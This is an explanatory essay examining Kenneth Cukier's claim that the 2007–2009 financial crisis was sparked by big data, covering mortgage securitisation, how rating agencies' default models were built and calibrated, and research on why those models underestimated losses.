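# Did big-data models cause the 2007–2009 financial crisis?

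## Who called it the first crisis sparked by big data, and what did the claim mean?

The financial crisis of 2007–2009 began in the American market for home loans and grew into the worst banking crisis since the 1930s. Borrowers with weak credit records defaulted in large numbers, and bonds that banks had built from their loans lost much of their value. The losses spread far beyond housing because banks, insurers and funds in many countries held such bonds or had lent money against them. The usual explanations are low interest rates, reckless lending, weak regulation or the way bankers were paid. In early 2010 a journalist proposed another cause, big data. The term refers to data sets too large for older methods of storage and analysis, and to the practice of drawing predictions from them.

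The claim comes from Kenneth Cukier's *Data, data everywhere*, a special report on information in the 27 February 2010 issue of The Economist, a British weekly. Most of the report is about shops, search engines and telescopes, but near the end of its opening article Cukier gave the crisis as an example of the harm big data can do. He said banks and rating agencies (firms that grade bonds by how likely they are to be repaid) had relied on models that needed enormous amounts of information but reflected real-world risks poorly. "This was the first crisis to be sparked by big data", he wrote, and he expected others to follow.

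Cukier returned to the subject once, in the closing article, where he counted the banks' failure to understand their own risks before the crisis among big data's many failures. Another was the American database of some 550,000 possible security threats, which did not stop Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab from boarding a flight to Detroit with a bomb on Christmas Day 2009. The pairing is odd because the database's problem was bad records. It was full of duplicates and lost names during back-ups. Cukier does not say whether the banks' problem was bad records, bad models or bad judgement.

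He offers no evidence beyond these few lines. He names no model and no bank, and his list of sources includes many on web commerce and business analytics but none on mortgage securities or bank risk. Other passages fit poorly with the claim. He praises banks' credit scores, which lenders compute from records of past transactions, as less subjective than a bank manager's word, although those scores were a standard part of subprime lending. The only company whose data he connects in any detail with the crisis is Li & Fung, which manages supply chains for retailers, and he reports that it saw the crisis coming in its customers' orders before the trend was apparent elsewhere. The claim is therefore very weak evidence, but it deserves more attention as a hypothesis, since banks and rating agencies did use statistical models that went badly wrong.

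### What "big data" meant in 2010

The term "big data" was still new to general readers. Cukier wrote that scientists and computer engineers had recently coined it for the explosion of digital information. It referred partly to size relative to the tools of the day. *Financial markets are at risk of a 'big data' crash*, an article from about 2013, applies it to data sets too large or too complex for standard software to manage efficiently. Cukier cites Wal-Mart, the American retailer, which handled more than a million customer transactions an hour and kept databases of more than 2.5 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). He also cites a trial by the credit-card company Visa in which Hadoop, free software that splits a job among many computers, cut the time needed to process 73 billion transactions from a month to 13 minutes.

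The claim also referred to a way of working that relied on statistical analysis of very large amounts of data. In the early 1990s IBM tried to build a French–English translation program from a few million documents of the Canadian parliament, and gave up. Google later used the same statistical approach on almost two trillion words, without teaching its computers any grammar, and the result was good enough for the public to use. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, told Cukier that people had overrated understanding and that statistical analysis could replace much of it. Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger (2013), in *The Rise of Big Data*, later put the idea as "n = all". Statisticians had once worked with small samples because data was hard to collect and store, but analysts could now often use nearly all the data available.

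The mortgage models may not have belonged to this movement, partly because it is unclear whether their data sets were large by its standards. Cukier himself mentions financial hedging, along with the paths of missiles, as an old use of quantitative analysis shortly before he calls the crisis the first of the big-data kind. The article on a "big data" crash treats such a crash in the markets as a future danger in an age of high-speed computerised trading, so its author apparently did not think that 2008 had already been one.

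### How a home loan became an AAA bond

It became normal for lenders to sell subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit records, rather than keep them and collect payments for thirty years. American lenders made $190 billion of these loans in 2001. In 2006 they made $600 billion, or 23.5% of all mortgage lending that year, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the panel that Congress set up in 2009 to investigate the crisis. Most of that lending was packaged into securities.

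One deal from that year shows the steps. New Century Financial, then the second-largest subprime lender in the country, made 3,949 loans with a combined balance of $881 million. A subsidiary of the investment bank Goldman Sachs bought them and sold them to a trust named GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2, a legal entity set up to keep the loans out of creditors' reach if either company went bankrupt. The trust paid for the loans by issuing bonds. Each month a servicing company collected the borrowers' instalments and passed them to the trust, which paid the bondholders. Bonds paid from the instalments on a pool of home loans are called mortgage-backed securities.

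The trust issued its bonds in layers, called tranches, which took losses in a fixed order. Suppose a pool holds 100 loans of $100,000 each, $10 million in all, and each default costs the pool $40,000 after the lender sells the house. The trust issues a senior tranche of $8 million, a middle tranche of $1.5 million and a junior tranche of $0.5 million against this pool. Losses go to the junior tranche until nothing is left of it, then to the middle tranche, then to the senior.

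| Loans in default | Loss to the pool | Junior tranche loses | Middle tranche loses | Senior tranche loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.4 million | $0.4 million (80%) | nothing | nothing |
| 25 | $1.0 million | $0.5 million (all) | $0.5 million (33%) | nothing |
| 50 | $2.0 million | $0.5 million (all) | $1.5 million (all) | nothing |
| 60 | $2.4 million | $0.5 million (all) | $1.5 million (all) | $0.4 million (5%) |

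Each tranche's loss in the table is min(max(*L* − *A*, 0), *B* − *A*), where *L* is the pool's loss, *A* is the pool loss at which the tranche starts to lose money, and *B* is the pool loss at which it is wiped out. For the middle tranche, *A* is $0.5 million and *B* is $2 million. A tranche's credit enhancement is the share of the pool that can be lost before the tranche loses anything. It is 5% for the middle tranche and 20% for the senior tranche.

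The design is attractive because half the borrowers can default before the senior holders lose any money, so a pool of doubtful loans yields a large amount of debt that looks very safe. The middle tranche pays in full at 12 defaults but pays back none of its principal at 50. In real deals the middle tranches were even thinner. Senior bonds made up 79% of the New Century deal, with credit enhancement of almost 21%, close to the invented pool, but one of its middle tranches absorbed only the losses between 3.90% and 5.15% of the pool. Surplus interest from the borrowers gave every tranche some extra protection at first. Even so, if a forecast of the pool's losses was wrong by a percentage point or two, a bond that looked sound could turn out to be worthless.

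Few buyers were going to study 3,949 loans, so they looked at the rating, a letter grade that expresses only an agency's opinion of a bond's credit risk. AAA is the top grade, and grades in the BBB range are the lowest that count as "investment grade". Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch dominated the business, and the firm that arranged a bond paid for its rating. To grade a tranche, an agency first estimated how likely the pool was to suffer losses of each possible size. It then worked out how much credit enhancement the tranche needed for its risk of loss to match the grade. A AAA tranche needed much more than a BBB one. The agencies used the models in Cukier's claim for these calculations. *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a 2010 staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, found that Moody's alone had rated $4.7 trillion of securities backed by home loans between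 2000 and 2007.

### Who bought the bonds

A US Senate subcommittee found in *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2011) that the buyers included pension funds, insurance companies, university endowments, municipalities and hedge funds. Its staff concluded that because the bonds were so complicated, investors often relied on the ratings to decide whether they could or should buy them. An AAA rating indicated that a bond was safe, and it also made the bond permissible for some investors to buy. Many pension funds and insurers had guidelines that capped their holdings of low-grade debt. Regulation also encouraged some investors to hold highly rated securities and restricted others to them, according to *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's final report.

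Demand for such bonds was also strong. Savings from abroad had poured into American government debt and pushed yields down, and foreign investors wanted something almost as safe that paid slightly more. Standard & Poor's stated in 2007 that an AAA grade should mean the same credit quality on a securitised bond as on a company's bond. Mortgage bonds tended to pay more than company bonds of the same grade, which might have made buyers suspicious. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, an economist at Berkeley, told the commission that overseas demand had given the American financial industry an irresistible chance to profit by bundling risky assets and selling the top layers as nearly safe.

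That left the middle layers, which paid more interest but were hard to sell because buyers would take losses soon after the bottom layers did. Bankers turned to the collateralised debt obligation, or CDO, a security that pools other debts and divides them into tranches. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, in *The CDO Machine*, another chapter of the final report, describes how bankers pooled tranches graded BBB or A from many mortgage deals and divided the pool into new layers, most of which then received AAA. A Credit Suisse banker told a conference of colleagues, "So we created the investor". The agencies accepted the bankers' argument that a mixture of many BBB bonds was much safer than any one of them, because if one failed, the next had only a small chance of failing at the same time.

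The safety of a CDO's AAA layer depended on that small chance, the default correlation. Suppose a CDO consists of middle tranches from fifty pools like the one in the table. Its AAA layer is safe if a handful of pools reach 50 defaults and the rest do well. But if all fifty pools reach 50 defaults, the CDO can't repay any principal, even to holders of its AAA layer, while holders of the pools' original senior tranches still lose nothing.

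CDO managers soon bought virtually all the BBB tranches of mortgage deals, and the high prices they paid drove out the more specialised investors who had once examined such bonds closely. Hedge funds often took the CDOs' own bottom layers, and other CDOs bought most of the middle. The commission found that Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, which put many of these deals together, often kept the top layers, which they thought safest. The insurer AIG sold protection on CDO tranches, promising to cover the holders' losses in return for regular payments. These firms ended up with some of the largest losses. The banks' decision to keep the top layers bears directly on Cukier's claim, because a bank that builds a bond it knows to be bad would normally sell it.

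### From falling house prices to Lehman's failure

American house prices peaked in the spring of 2006, and mortgage defaults began to rise steeply the same year. Traders in subprime bonds noticed within months. One index tracked the price of insurance against default on BBB-rated bonds, most of them backed by loans from the first half of 2006, and it fell as the insurance became more expensive. It dropped from 95 to below 75 in the first two months of 2007, and by 24 July it stood near 54. Investors had lost confidence in the BBB bonds but still trusted the AAA bonds, whose matching index was above 96 that day.

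New Century filed for bankruptcy on 2 April 2007. In the week of 9 July, the rating agencies downgraded bonds from almost half of the previous year's main class of subprime deals, including the junior tranches of GSAMP Trust 2006-NC2. Downgrades themselves did damage by raising the capital that regulated holders had to set aside and by forcing some money market funds, which could own only highly rated assets, to sell. On 31 July, two hedge funds of the investment bank Bear Stearns filed for bankruptcy after heavy losses on mortgage securities. On 9 August, the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer price their American mortgage holdings, and banks became reluctant to lend to one another.

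Bear Stearns itself nearly failed in March 2008, and JPMorgan Chase bought it with support from the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. On 7 September the government announced it was taking control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies at the centre of the ordinary mortgage market. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with large property holdings, filed for bankruptcy on 15 September. A day later the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion because the insurer could not meet its partners' demands for collateral. The panic that followed turned a recession that had begun in December 2007 into what was then the deepest since the Second World War.

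### Three readings of the claim

"Sparked" is vague, so Cukier's claim can mean at least three things. Each needs different evidence and could be true or false regardless of the others.

Taken literally, the claim means that the models caused the crisis. Without them, the rating agencies could not have given AAA ratings to so much subprime debt, investors bound by ratings could not have bought it, and lenders would have had less money to lend. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission gave this reading some support, judging that the models behind the CDOs "proved tragically wrong" and that the big arrangers had believed them. But the spark it named was the collapse of a housing bubble fed by low interest rates, easy credit, scant regulation and toxic mortgages. Some of the people who sold CDOs also seem to have cared little about the models. Michael Lamont, who had helped to run the CDO business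 at Deutsche Bank, told the commission that it was not his job to decide whether the agencies' assumptions were right. The causal reading holds only if better models would have changed what such people did.

A more modest reading is that the models failed to warn of the crisis. Banks and supervisors measured risk with tools such as value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely, and these tools did not signal the danger in time. Failure to warn is much easier to establish than causation, since it only requires comparing forecasts with outcomes, but it proves less, because the same models would also have missed a crisis with other causes. The more interesting question is then whether anyone with different methods or data did better, as Li & Fung did with its order book.

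The remaining possibility is that people trusted the models too much because so much data went into them. This seems closest to what Cukier had in mind, as he complained that the models missed the real risks despite using so much data. It is also the only reading in which the amount of data matters, since a model built on a few hundred observations can cause harm or fail to warn just as easily as one built on a few billion.

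It is the hardest of the three to show, though, because it is about why people believed what they did. Wing Chau, whose firms managed CDOs mostly for Merrill Lynch, told the commission that he had relied on the rating agencies, and that the stability and consistency of the ratings had lulled him and many other investors. He was describing trust in a good track record, which a person can have without knowing or caring how much data is behind that record.

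## How much data fed the rating agencies' mortgage models?

To rate a mortgage bond, an agency needed a file describing the loans in the new pool and a record of how older loans had turned out. Its staff used the record to estimate how each feature of a loan affects the chance of default. The file was detailed, but nobody at the agency checked whether it was accurate. The record of older loans probably covered fewer than a million mortgages in the models that Standard & Poor's actually used, and a little over half a million in one of Moody's. Those samples are large by statistical standards but small compared with the databases that Cukier had in mind.

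### From the loan file to the AAA rating

The bank or lender arranging a bond first sent the agency a "tape", a computer file on the loans. Frank Raiter, who ran the residential mortgage group at Standard & Poor's from 1995 to 2005, described the process in a statement to the Senate inquiry behind *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. By 2003 a tape typically covered a thousand loans, and some covered ten thousand or more, with at least 85 data points on each loan, including the borrower's credit score, the type of interest rate, and the price and location of the house. At 85 data points a loan, the tape for New Century's 3,949 mortgages would have held more than 335,000 values. Raiter considered a model absolutely necessary for that much information.

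The agency's software looked for entries that broke its criteria, but its analysts did not check the loan data against borrowers' actual incomes or houses' actual values. Instead, the issuer guaranteed that the data was accurate and promised to buy back any loan it had misdescribed. Several firms that gave such guarantees, including Lehman Brothers and Bear Stearns, later collapsed or needed a rescue.

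Sometimes the agency's managers wanted a rating without any loan data. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis* (2009), the record of an October 2008 hearing, contains an example from 2001. A colleague wanted Raiter's group to rate a mortgage bond that was going into a CDO. When Raiter asked for the loan data, the executive in charge, Richard Gugliada, replied that any such request was "totally unreasonable" because most investors did not have the data. Raiter's group never rated the bond.

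When there was a tape, the model estimated two things for each loan: the probability that the borrower would default, and the share of the loan that would be lost in a default. Multiplying them gives the expected loss. In the earlier pool of 100 loans of $100,000 each, every default costs $40,000. If each borrower has a 10% chance of defaulting, the expected loss is 10% × 40% = 4% of the pool, or $400,000.

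Staff of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission listed about twenty features that Moody's considered for subprime pools. One of the most important was the size of the loan relative to the value of the house. In one sample pool, raising that ratio by ten percentage points increased the expected loss from 2.96% to 4.76%. Moody's also multiplied its estimate by a factor for the quality of the lender, so an analyst's opinion of a lender could raise or lower the estimate for all of its loans.

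An AAA bond has to withstand losses much larger than the mortgage pool's expected loss. Standard & Poor's and Fitch graded a bond by its probability of default, and Moody's by its holders' average expected loss. A tranche's expected loss is the sum, over all possible pool losses *L*, of *p*(*L*) × *T*(*L*), where *p*(*L*) is the probability of that pool loss and *T*(*L*) is the tranche's resulting loss.

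Moody's benchmark for its top grade was an expected loss below 0.0016% over five years, or $16 on a $1 million bond. For a bond of the same size at the upper end of the BBB range, the benchmark was $6,050.

The $8 million senior tranche in the example could therefore have an expected loss of at most $128. Suppose the tranche loses money only if there are 60 defaults, in which case it loses $400,000. The chance of 60 defaults then has to be at most 128 ÷ 400,000, or about one in 3,000. If the true chance is one in 500, the tranche shouldn't be rated AAA, but it would be very hard to distinguish these two probabilities using data on past loans.

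If the expected loss was too high, the bank could make the senior tranche smaller, which raised its credit enhancement. Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, told the House hearing that in 2006 subprime deals, about 500 mortgages in a pool of 1,000 could default before AAA holders lost anything. The senior tranche in the example has the same margin.

A committee then had to approve the result, but its role differed between the two agencies. At Moody's, the lead analyst presented the deal, and the members could adjust the figures before they voted. Raiter wrote that the committee at Standard & Poor's did not vote on the result of the pool analysis, and that the chair only confirmed that the analysts had followed every step. A second committee reviewed the legal documents a few weeks later. Sharma (2008), the company's president, gave committees a larger role in *Testimony of Deven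 Sharma*, telling Congress that they made every rating decision and brought a greater breadth of judgement to it. Raiter's account is more specific, and it fits the way the company sold its model. Lenders and banks could buy a copy, and the company promised them the same answers that its own analysts got, a promise it would have broken if committees had often overruled the model.

### LEVELS and the version that Standard & Poor's never used

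Before 1996, Standard & Poor's calculated credit enhancement using fixed rules that scored each loan on its features. Its 1996 model, LEVELS, replaced those rules with an equation estimated from the histories of past loans, and the borrower's credit score became one of its main variables. Standard & Poor's had no records of how individual loans had performed, although Raiter believed when he joined that the rating agencies had enormous amounts of data. The company had to get the records for the 1996 model from its own customers, and it later bought more from data vendors.

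According to Raiter's 2010 Senate statement, the 1996 version of the model drew on about 250,000 loans, and the next version, released in late 2002 or early 2003, drew on about 650,000. His team had also collected data on about 2.8 million loans for the version after that, and by early 2004 it had a preliminary analysis and a new equation. The results suggested that the model in use was underestimating the risk of some subprime loans and some "Alt-A" loans, which ranked between prime and subprime and often lacked full proof of income. Raiter asked for money in three successive annual budgets to finish the new version, and management refused each time without giving a reason. The company adjusted the existing model in March 2005, about a year after the preliminary analysis, but as far as Raiter knew, it never used the version built on 2.8 million loans.

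Raiter (2008), in *Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, his written statement for the House hearing, had given different figures.

| Version of LEVELS | Loans, according to Raiter in 2008 | Loans, according to Raiter in 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 1998–99 | 900,000 | no figure |
| 2001 | 2.5 million, never used | no figure |
| 2002–03 | no figure | 650,000 |
| Late 2003 to early 2004 | 9.5 million, never used | 2.8 million, never used |

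Raiter said in 2008 that his dates were approximate and from memory, but his two accounts also conflict on other points. The largest data set is more than three times as big in one account as in the other. In the earlier account, the company stopped updating the model after 1999, but in the later one it introduced a new version in 2002 or 2003. The figures may count different things, such as loans collected and loans used in the final equation, but Raiter does not explain the difference. In both accounts, the models in use drew on fewer than a million loans, and a much larger data set went unused.

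Other evidence confirms that the company planned a new version, but not how much data it would use. Insurance Journal (2013), reporting on a lawsuit that the US Justice Department had just brought against Standard & Poor's, wrote that the company had planned in 2004 to add a broader set of past loans to its mortgage model, which would have given it better comparisons for the riskier loans then going into bonds. The trade magazine Financial Advisor reported that, according to the same complaint, the company meant to introduce the update, LEVELS 6.0, at the start of 2005 but never released it. The magazine's heading for this part of the story was "642,000 Loans". If that is the size of the new version's data set, it is less than a quarter of Raiter's 2.8 million.

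None of these data sets was especially large for its time. The 2002–03 version of LEVELS had 650,000 loans, and Wal-Mart recorded that many sales in about 40 minutes. If each loan came with 85 data points, the whole set had about 55 million values, which would fit on a compact disc. Even the 2.8 million loans would equal less than three hours of Wal-Mart's sales. A loan history contains more information than a till receipt, and the monthly payment records would add to the total. But an ordinary computer of the period could have handled the LEVELS data, so it is a poor example of big data in Cukier's sense.

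Sharma answered Raiter's criticism at the same House hearing, saying that many of the company's analysts had tested the proposed model and found it "not as reliable analytically". Later that day he said only that they had not firmly concluded that it would be more reliable. He added that the company had updated LEVELS eight times since Raiter left, or two to three times a year. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's web page for the hearing, *Committee Holds Hearing on the Credit Rating Agencies and the Financial Crisis*, lists a summary of changes to LEVELS between 2001 and 2008.

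The number of updates reveals little about how much data the model used, because an update can change one assumption and leave the loan data as it was. Sharma did not tell the committee that any of the eight updates had used the larger data set. He had not been at the company in 2004, and he gave no results from the tests. But Raiter was defending a model that his own team had built, and if the company's analysts did find it less reliable, the company had a technical reason not to adopt it.

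No court decided between them. The California Attorney General alleged in a separate lawsuit that Standard & Poor's had suppressed necessary updates to LEVELS to protect its market share. The company settled with the Justice Department and its state partners in 2015 for $1.375 billion, and Fortune (2015) reported that the settlement contained no findings that the company had broken the law. The Justice Department announced that the company's executives had admitted that business relationships influenced the timing of model updates, but the admission concerned the model for CDOs, not LEVELS.

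### How Moody's overruled its own data

Moody's used an older method for subprime pools from about 1996 until the end of 2006. Its analysts estimated a pool's average loss and how much the actual loss might differ from it. They then assumed that possible losses followed a lognormal curve, which has a long tail of heavy losses. The data came from the Mortgage Bankers Association, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, private mortgage insurers and the agency's own records of pools it had rated.

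In 2003 Moody's introduced a simulation called M3 for pools of safer loans. It drew on data about more than 500,000 mortgages from a company called Loan Performance, and ran each new pool through 1,250 economic scenarios with different interest rates, unemployment and house prices. House prices in these scenarios rose by about 4% a year on average. Moody's began using a similar model for riskier loans, M3 Subprime, only in late 2006, after American house prices had peaked. It had therefore rated most of the boom's subprime bonds with its older method.

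The best account of M3 Subprime comes from Roger Stein, who led the group that built it, in a May 2010 interview published by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission as *Key Excerpts from FCIC Staff Interview of Roger Stein*. His team first estimated the model's parameters from historical data. When they ran sample pools through it, the mortgage analysts at Moody's thought the predicted losses were too low, both on average and in the tail. The team then calibrated the model, changing its parameters until the losses matched the analysts' views.

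One of the main changes Stein's team made was to lower the general rate of early repayment in the model and make it respond less to rising house prices. Borrowers usually repay early by selling the house or taking out a new loan. Once they have repaid, they can't default, so a model that predicts many early repayments will predict small losses even on risky loans. The team also set the risk of loans with weak paperwork higher than it had been in the data.

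Stein thought a modeller could do without calibration only if the data were plentiful and covered several economic cycles, the model described the problem completely and correctly, and the world stayed much as it was. He did not believe that any of these conditions held for subprime mortgages. Moody's could have calibrated the model to market prices for default insurance instead of to its analysts' opinions, but Stein recalled that those prices implied very little risk at the time.

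To calculate the AAA requirement, Moody's took each pool's largest loss across the 1,250 scenarios and multiplied it by a factor greater than two. The result was the starting point for the AAA bonds' credit enhancement. Analysts could then adjust it for the particular deal and test whether the order of payments protected the bonds. If a pool lost 9% of its value in the worst scenario, a factor of 2.2 would raise the figure to about 20%, and a factor of 2.8 would raise it to about 25%. That difference is more than four times the thickness of the narrow middle tranche in the New Century deal.

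Moody's chose the factor so that the results for a set of typical pools would match what its analysts considered a reasonable extreme loss. Stein said the historical data gave "no guidance" on this. According to the simulation, a loss as heavy as the worst of 1,250 scenarios should occur about once in 1,250 tries, yet the analysts wanted the AAA bonds to withstand more than twice that loss. They evidently did not trust the model's estimates of extreme losses, even after helping to correct its parameters.

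Bubb asked why Moody's needed a model at all if its analysts' beliefs decided the answer. Stein replied that a model made the ratings easier for outsiders to understand and ranked different pools consistently. He also thought the data was a very good guide to relationships that analysts could not have worked out in their heads, such as how early repayment depends on a loan's terms. He considered it a poor guide to the level of losses because the historical figures were probably too optimistic.

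This is evidence against the idea that Moody's trusted its model because so much data had gone into it. The data helped analysts judge which of two pools was riskier, but they relied largely on opinion to decide how much protection an AAA bond needed. They were right to think that history understated the risk, but they raised their loss estimates by too little.

### Raiter and Stein on the value of more data

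Raiter believed that if Standard & Poor's had put the version with the larger data set of 2.8 million loans into use in late 2004 or early 2005, the riskiest pools of 2005 to 2007 would have needed much more credit enhancement. In his view, deals made from the worst subprime and Alt-A loans would no longer have been worth doing, and lenders might have found it unprofitable to make more such loans. He did not estimate how much enhancement the new version would have required, and a small increase might have had little effect on lending. The evidence for his conclusion is therefore thin, although his team's finding that LEVELS understated some risks is believable.

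Stein doubted that more history would have been enough. By 2010 his group had run experiments that included data from the crisis itself, and the model still could not produce large enough losses in the tail from historical data alone. He did not describe the experiments in any detail, and Moody's stood to benefit from the conclusion that no data could have predicted the losses. Standard & Poor's made a similar argument. Sharma wrote that its assumptions had drawn on market events as far back as the Great Depression and had still badly underestimated the losses. When the government later threatened to sue, Standard & Poor's (2013) protested that virtually everyone had failed to predict the full scale of the housing downturn.

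Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, blamed much of the disaster on the agencies' conflicts of interest. But he also told the House hearing that subprime lending had no strong history to learn from, and that even with accurate loan data there was "no good model in existence". Raiter worried mostly about new kinds of loan that the old data set covered badly, while Stein worried about a national fall in house prices deeper than any in the modern records. If Stein was right, Standard & Poor's could have used all 2.8 million loans and still have asked for too little protection on the bonds it rated AAA.

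## Why did models of mortgage default underestimate the losses?

Economists have since used data on millions of subprime loans to test Raiter's worry about new kinds of loan and Stein's about house prices. Some have also found false entries in many of the loan files. There is good evidence for all three faults. The largest error seems to have been in the forecasts of house prices, which analysts supplied to their default models as outside inputs.

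### What Lehman Brothers expected if house prices fell

A borrower who loses a job can sell the house or take out a new loan as long as the house is worth more than the debt. Few borrowers default while prices are rising, even if many are in trouble. Once the house is worth less than the debt, this way out closes. A forecast of mortgage losses therefore needs an estimate of where house prices will go and an estimate of how strongly defaults respond to them. Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2008), in *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, wrote this as

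d*f*/d*t* = d*f*/d*p* × d*p*/d*t*

where *f* is foreclosures, *p* is house prices and *t* is time. They wanted to know which of the two terms on the right the industry had got wrong, so they read what analysts at five large banks had written about subprime bonds between 2004 and 2006.

Akhil Mago and Sihan Shu of Lehman Brothers published the most revealing of the banks' reports on 15 August 2005. They forecast the losses on a pool of new subprime loans for five paths of house prices and gave each path a probability. An earlier account named the banks but did not say which had written which report, and *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?* (Foote, Gerardi and Willen, 2012) later identified the source of this one.

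| Scenario | House prices | Probability | Loss on the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | rise 11% a year | 15% | between 1% and 6% |
| Modestly aggressive | rise 8% a year | 15% | between 1% and 6% |
| Base | growth slows to 5% a year by the end of 2005 | 50% | between 1% and 6% |
| Pessimistic | flat for three years, then rise 5% a year | 15% | 11.1% |
| Meltdown | fall 5% a year for three years, then rise 5% a year | 5% | 17.1% |

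Three years of 5% falls would take about 14% off house prices. If lenders recover half of what they are owed on each foreclosed loan, a 17.1% loss means they foreclose on about a third of the pool. Prices then fell slightly faster than in the meltdown scenario, and by 2012 the expected loss on comparable deals was about 22%. Lehman's forecast for falling prices was somewhat low but not far off. But its analysts gave falling prices a 5% chance and, according to Gerardi and colleagues, did not discuss what would follow. The probability-weighted average of the losses in the table is between 3.3% and 7.3%, depending on the exact losses in the top three scenarios.

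Analysts at JPMorgan also understood how much house prices mattered. In April 2006 they compared subprime loans made in 2003 across cities. In Greeley, Colorado, where prices had risen by 6% since the loans were made, 20% of borrowers were behind on their payments. In Bakersfield, California, where prices had risen by 88%, only 2% were behind. Gerardi and colleagues extended the bank's fitted curve to a 20% fall in prices, which implied that 35% of borrowers would be behind and that the pool would lose 4% within two years. The actual figures for a comparable set of deals in 2008 were 39% and 4.27%. Data from a national boom could thus be used to estimate losses in a bust, because prices in some cities had risen very little.

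Standard & Poor's did much worse. In September 2005 it tested a scenario in which house prices fell over two years by 30% for half of a mortgage pool and by 10% for the other half. Although this fall was steeper than the one in Lehman's meltdown scenario, the agency forecast a loss of only 5.82% and concluded that no investment-grade tranche would default or even lose its rating. Its forecast for the first three years, about 3.4%, was close to the actual loss, but it failed to predict the heavy losses that came later. Analysts at one of the five banks ran the same scenario that December, forecast a loss more than twice as large, and wrote that the agency's numbers "greatly understate the risk".

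Deborah Lucas, an economist who discussed the paper at its first presentation, thought it unlikely that Standard & Poor's had misjudged how defaults respond to prices. She suspected it had misjudged default correlation instead. That could explain why its ratings were too generous, but it can't explain the 5.82%, because correlation affects how widely a pool's losses vary around their average without changing the average. The agency seems to have underestimated how many borrowers would default even in a bust it had described quite well.

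### What a model built in 2004 would have predicted

Bank analysts might have been right about falling prices through luck or good judgement, so Gerardi and colleagues also tested what the analysts could have learned from the data alone. They worked as a modeller could have at the end of 2004, using records from LoanPerformance, the company that supplied the data for Moody's M3.

The first model used only the features of the loans and borrowers, not house prices. It was fitted to about two million subprime loans made between 1999 and 2004, of which 4.60% had defaulted within a year. When applied to 1.5 million loans made in 2005 and 2006, it predicted that 4.55% would default, but 9.28% did.

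The newer loans were riskier in some ways. The share with a recorded second loan on the same house had risen from 7.5% to 24%, and more borrowers had given incomplete proof of income. But average credit scores had also risen a little and interest rates had fallen, which lowered the risk the model predicted. It even rated the loans of 2006 as safer than those of 2000, so a modeller who looked only at the loan files would have seen no reason for alarm.

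Next, they added house prices. The new model estimated each loan's monthly chance of default or early repayment, and they gave it the actual path of house prices, interest rates, unemployment and oil prices after 2004, as if the modeller had known the future. It predicted that 9.3% of the loans made in 2005 would default within three years, compared with 7.9% of those made in 2004, and that early repayments would fall from 68% to 57%. Both changes were in the right direction, but the real increase in defaults was far larger. The model predicted too many defaults for the 2004 loans and too few for the 2005 loans.

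The models may have underestimated losses because the national records contained almost no period of falling house prices and followed loans instead of people. If a struggling borrower refinanced twice and then defaulted, the records would show two repaid loans and one default, even though refinancing had only postponed the default.

Data from Massachusetts avoided both problems. House prices there fell by more than 20% between 1988 and 1992, and researchers could use public property records to follow each owner from purchase to sale or foreclosure. Gerardi and colleagues fitted one model to the records from 1990 to 2004, which included much of the bust, and another to the boom years alone. They again gave both models the actual house prices, then compared the forecasts with foreclosures up to the end of 2007 among people who had bought with subprime loans.

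| Records used | Share of foreclosures predicted, 2004 buyers | Share of foreclosures predicted, 2005 buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–2004 | a little over half | about one-third |
| 2000–2004 | almost 85% | 63% |

Surprisingly, the model based on longer records, which included a bust, did worse. Few people in the early 1990s had bought homes with subprime loans, and those who did were probably unlike the buyers of 2005. In the longer records, a subprime buyer was 3.4 times as likely as a similar prime buyer to lose the home, compared with 5.5 times in the boom years alone. The longer records contained more information about falling prices, but their information about subprime buyers was less relevant, and in this case that mattered more.

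The boom-years model was estimated on data that included almost no owners who owed more than their homes were worth. It could still forecast their behaviour because its equation assumed a curve of a particular shape, which happened to remain accurate beyond the range of the data. Nicholas Souleles, the other economist who discussed the paper, objected that nobody in 2004 could have known which shape would work. The paper similarly acknowledges that results depended on the choice of model, and that an analyst who wanted to stay optimistic could have picked the version that predicted the fewest defaults.

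### Why a fall in prices seemed so unlikely

Analysts at one of the five banks wrote in December 2005 that the risk of a national fall in house prices "appears remote". National prices had not fallen over a full year since at least 1972, and the regional falls since then had all come with deep regional recessions, which few economists were predicting. A month earlier, analysts at another bank had pointed out the weakness of this argument, which was that inflation had hidden frequent falls in real prices.

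The boom was also a reason to worry about a fall in prices. The economist Robert Shiller had calculated that American house prices rose by less than 1% a year above inflation between 1890 and 2004. Lehman's base scenario of 5% growth a year before inflation was already optimistic by that standard, and its analysts thought even faster growth was more likely than any of the bad outcomes. An event with a 5% chance does sometimes happen, so the crash alone doesn't prove them wrong. But the long record suggests that they should have given a fall much more weight after such a steep rise.

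JPMorgan's analysts remained optimistic after the first bad news. They reported signs of stabilisation in house prices from December 2006 until March 2007. In September 2007 they headed a report "Near the bottom", but the November heading began with "UGLY!".

Deborah Lucas doubted that such reports show what investors really believed. Banks publish research partly to sell securities, and giving a crash a high probability would have amounted to advising investors not to buy. She also noted that by 2004 the extra interest on risky company debt had dropped to less than half its historical average, which suggested to her that investors had become unusually willing to take risks. If so, some buyers knew the danger and accepted it, and better models would not have changed their minds. The banks' own losses are evidence against the reports being mere salesmanship, but they could reflect either honest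 optimism or a large appetite for risk.

### When lenders and borrowers changed

Even when given the actual house prices, the models predicted too few defaults among loans made in 2005. One likely reason is that these loans were riskier than earlier loans with the same credit score and the same size relative to the house's value.

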